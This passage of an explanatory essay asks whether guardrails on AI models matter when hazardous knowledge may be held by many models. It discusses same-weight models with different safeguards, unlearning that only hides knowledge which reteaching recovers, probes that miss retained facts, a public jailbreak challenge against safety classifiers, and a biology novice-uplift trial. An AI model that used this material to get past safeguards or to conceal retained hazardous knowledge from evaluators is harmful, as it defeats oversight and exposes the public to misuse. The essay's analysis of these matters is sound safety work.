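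Anthropic has since released two versions of a single model that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes them as "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in these fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. (A passage about testing describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, which doesn't match the rest of the document.)

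When two companies' models respond differently to a question, the cause could be a difference in training text, size or guardrails. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only the guardrails differ. If Mythos 5.1 answers a vetted biologist's question and a monitor blocks the same question on Fable 5.1, both models still hold the same information.

This case strongly supports premise 4, but it also shows that the premise establishes little by itself. If the training text had contained nothing about Quillbeck, neither Mythos 5.1 nor Fable 5.1 would hold any information about the town, because relaxing a guardrail adds none. Comparing two versions of one model also cannot show whether another company's model holds the same facts.

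Guardrails can also mislead a tester about which model is answering. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, when the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 flagged a request, the system could pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user. A tester who overlooked the notice would mistake gaps in Opus 4.8's knowledge for gaps in Fable 5's. Refusals also make it harder for Anthropic to test what its own models know. Because refusals lower test scores, Anthropic ran some biology tests for the 5.1 models on an earlier version without refusal training, and even that version occasionally refused.

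### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

Unlearning is supposed to change what a model encodes, so if it worked well, premise 4 would need an exception. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One set of facts they used was the years of major twentieth-century events.

After unlearning had lowered the model's scores, the researchers retaught it four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, so relearning the date of one event shouldn't help with the date of another. The model would have had to guess the remaining dates if unlearning had deleted them. But if unlearning had only made the model less likely to give dates, reteaching some of them might make it more likely to give the others too.

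Most of the untaught dates came back. Deeb and Roger measured this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after reteaching / accuracy of the original model after the same reteaching

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This held for the historical dates, for general academic questions and for proxy knowledge. The figure is slightly flattering to recovery because accuracy includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% on a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The unlearned model would then score 0.88 × 80 = 70.4%, and it would have kept

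(70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 83%

of the original model's advantage over guessing. That is still most of it. With one of the methods, the dates returned even after unlearning strong enough to do serious damage to the model's other knowledge.

The likely reason is that these methods reward a model for changing its output, or the internal activity that leads to the output. Blocking a fact earns the same reward as deleting it, so the training does not favour deletion.

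The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before the unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same reteaching, so if the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% is close to what complete deletion would produce. Unlearning can therefore remove some information, at least when the model has just learned it. But hazardous information usually comes from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning seem more thorough than it is.

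They also point out that probes can fail to find knowledge that is still in the parameters. Probes found little in models treated with one of the three methods, although other tests could recover the knowledge. So a probe like the one in *Inside-Out* can provide evidence that a model encodes a fact, but it can't show that the fact is absent.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little sign that the problem has gone away. Circuit breaking, a related method, left knowledge behind in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, and Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model relearned biology much faster than their filtered one. In the LLaVA experiment, unlearning changed the answers far more than the representations, as one would expect if the knowledge were still there, though this doesn't prove that it was. These studies cover only some of the available methods, so a newer one may do better.

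Premise 4 therefore holds for refusal training, monitors and access limits. It also mostly holds for unlearning so far, but it doesn't cover everything a developer can do. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the training text and repeat pretraining, which is reasonable for a model that already exists. For new models, O'Brien and colleagues have since shown that filtering can take little compute.

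### Whether guardrails are pointless if every model holds the information

Suppose that every capable model did hold the same hazardous facts. It might then seem that guardrails achieve nothing, because a person who can't get a fact from one model will get it from another. According to this weakest-link argument, only the cheapest source matters:

cost of getting the fact = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where each c is the time, money and risk involved in getting the fact from one of the n models. If that takes 50 hours with a guarded model and one hour with an unguarded one, a company that doubles its model's protection to 100 hours leaves the minimum at one hour.

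The weakest-link argument depends mostly on open-weight models, because people who run such a model themselves can remove its safeguards. If an open-weight model holds Quillbeck's founding year, no guardrail on Fable 5.1 can keep the year secret. The argument is right for a short fact like this, because the year is the same whichever model supplies it.

The argument is less convincing where the quality of the help matters. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag can be longer on particular skills, such as computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that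 public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be closer to eight months.

While open-weight models lag behind, a guardrail on a leading model can block help that no open-weight model provides. Suppose someone wants to repair the clock on Quillbeck's market hall. An open-weight model gives instructions that work 10% of the time, and a closed model gives instructions that work 60% of the time. Both models contain a lot of information about clocks, but blocking the closed one reduces this person's chance of success from 60% to 10%. A delay also gives other people time to prepare. For example, Anthropic sells a product based on Mythos 5.1 that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. If a company repairs a flaw before open-weight models catch up, those models can't help anyone exploit it.

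(A lag in capability is not the same as a lag in facts. On the obscure questions in Li's test, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored well below the closed model GPT-5.5, but practically every large model knew the common facts. So an open-weight model may already hold one fact that a closed model guards, and go on lacking another for years.)

Guardrails also make misuse slower and easier to detect. In a public challenge with an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, only four of the 339 people who got past the first question got past all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic expects that someone trying to cause serious harm would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives the company many opportunities to notice. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough. No company monitors a person who runs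 an open-weight model at home, so detection helps only if guarded models are sufficiently better to attract the people a company wants to detect.

The weakest-link argument also depends on all models holding the same information, and the evidence on rare facts and filtering contradicts this. If only a few models hold a fact, the guardrails on those models matter more, because people have fewer other places to find it. Even where the argument succeeds, it is mainly a reason for developers of open-weight models to filter their training text. Other developers can't know in advance which facts will be available elsewhere, so the argument gives them little reason to abandon their guardrails.

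### From an answer to a result

A person who gets information from a model still has to put it into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this step in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model a dual-use procedure, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers can't explain the result.

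Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance, but so few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

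Several other measures favoured the group with AI. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or with a more than doubled chance of success.

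Part of the difficulty seems to have been practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The models also often recommended the wrong materials on one task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. People who used AI more heavily didn't do better at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers checked this.

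Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. AISI's studies, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, are less reassuring. In an Anthropic exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. The graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of general biologists from those of plant specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But these were trained scientists, and they only had to produce a plan. In separate tests of the same model, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others tended to repeat them in later work.
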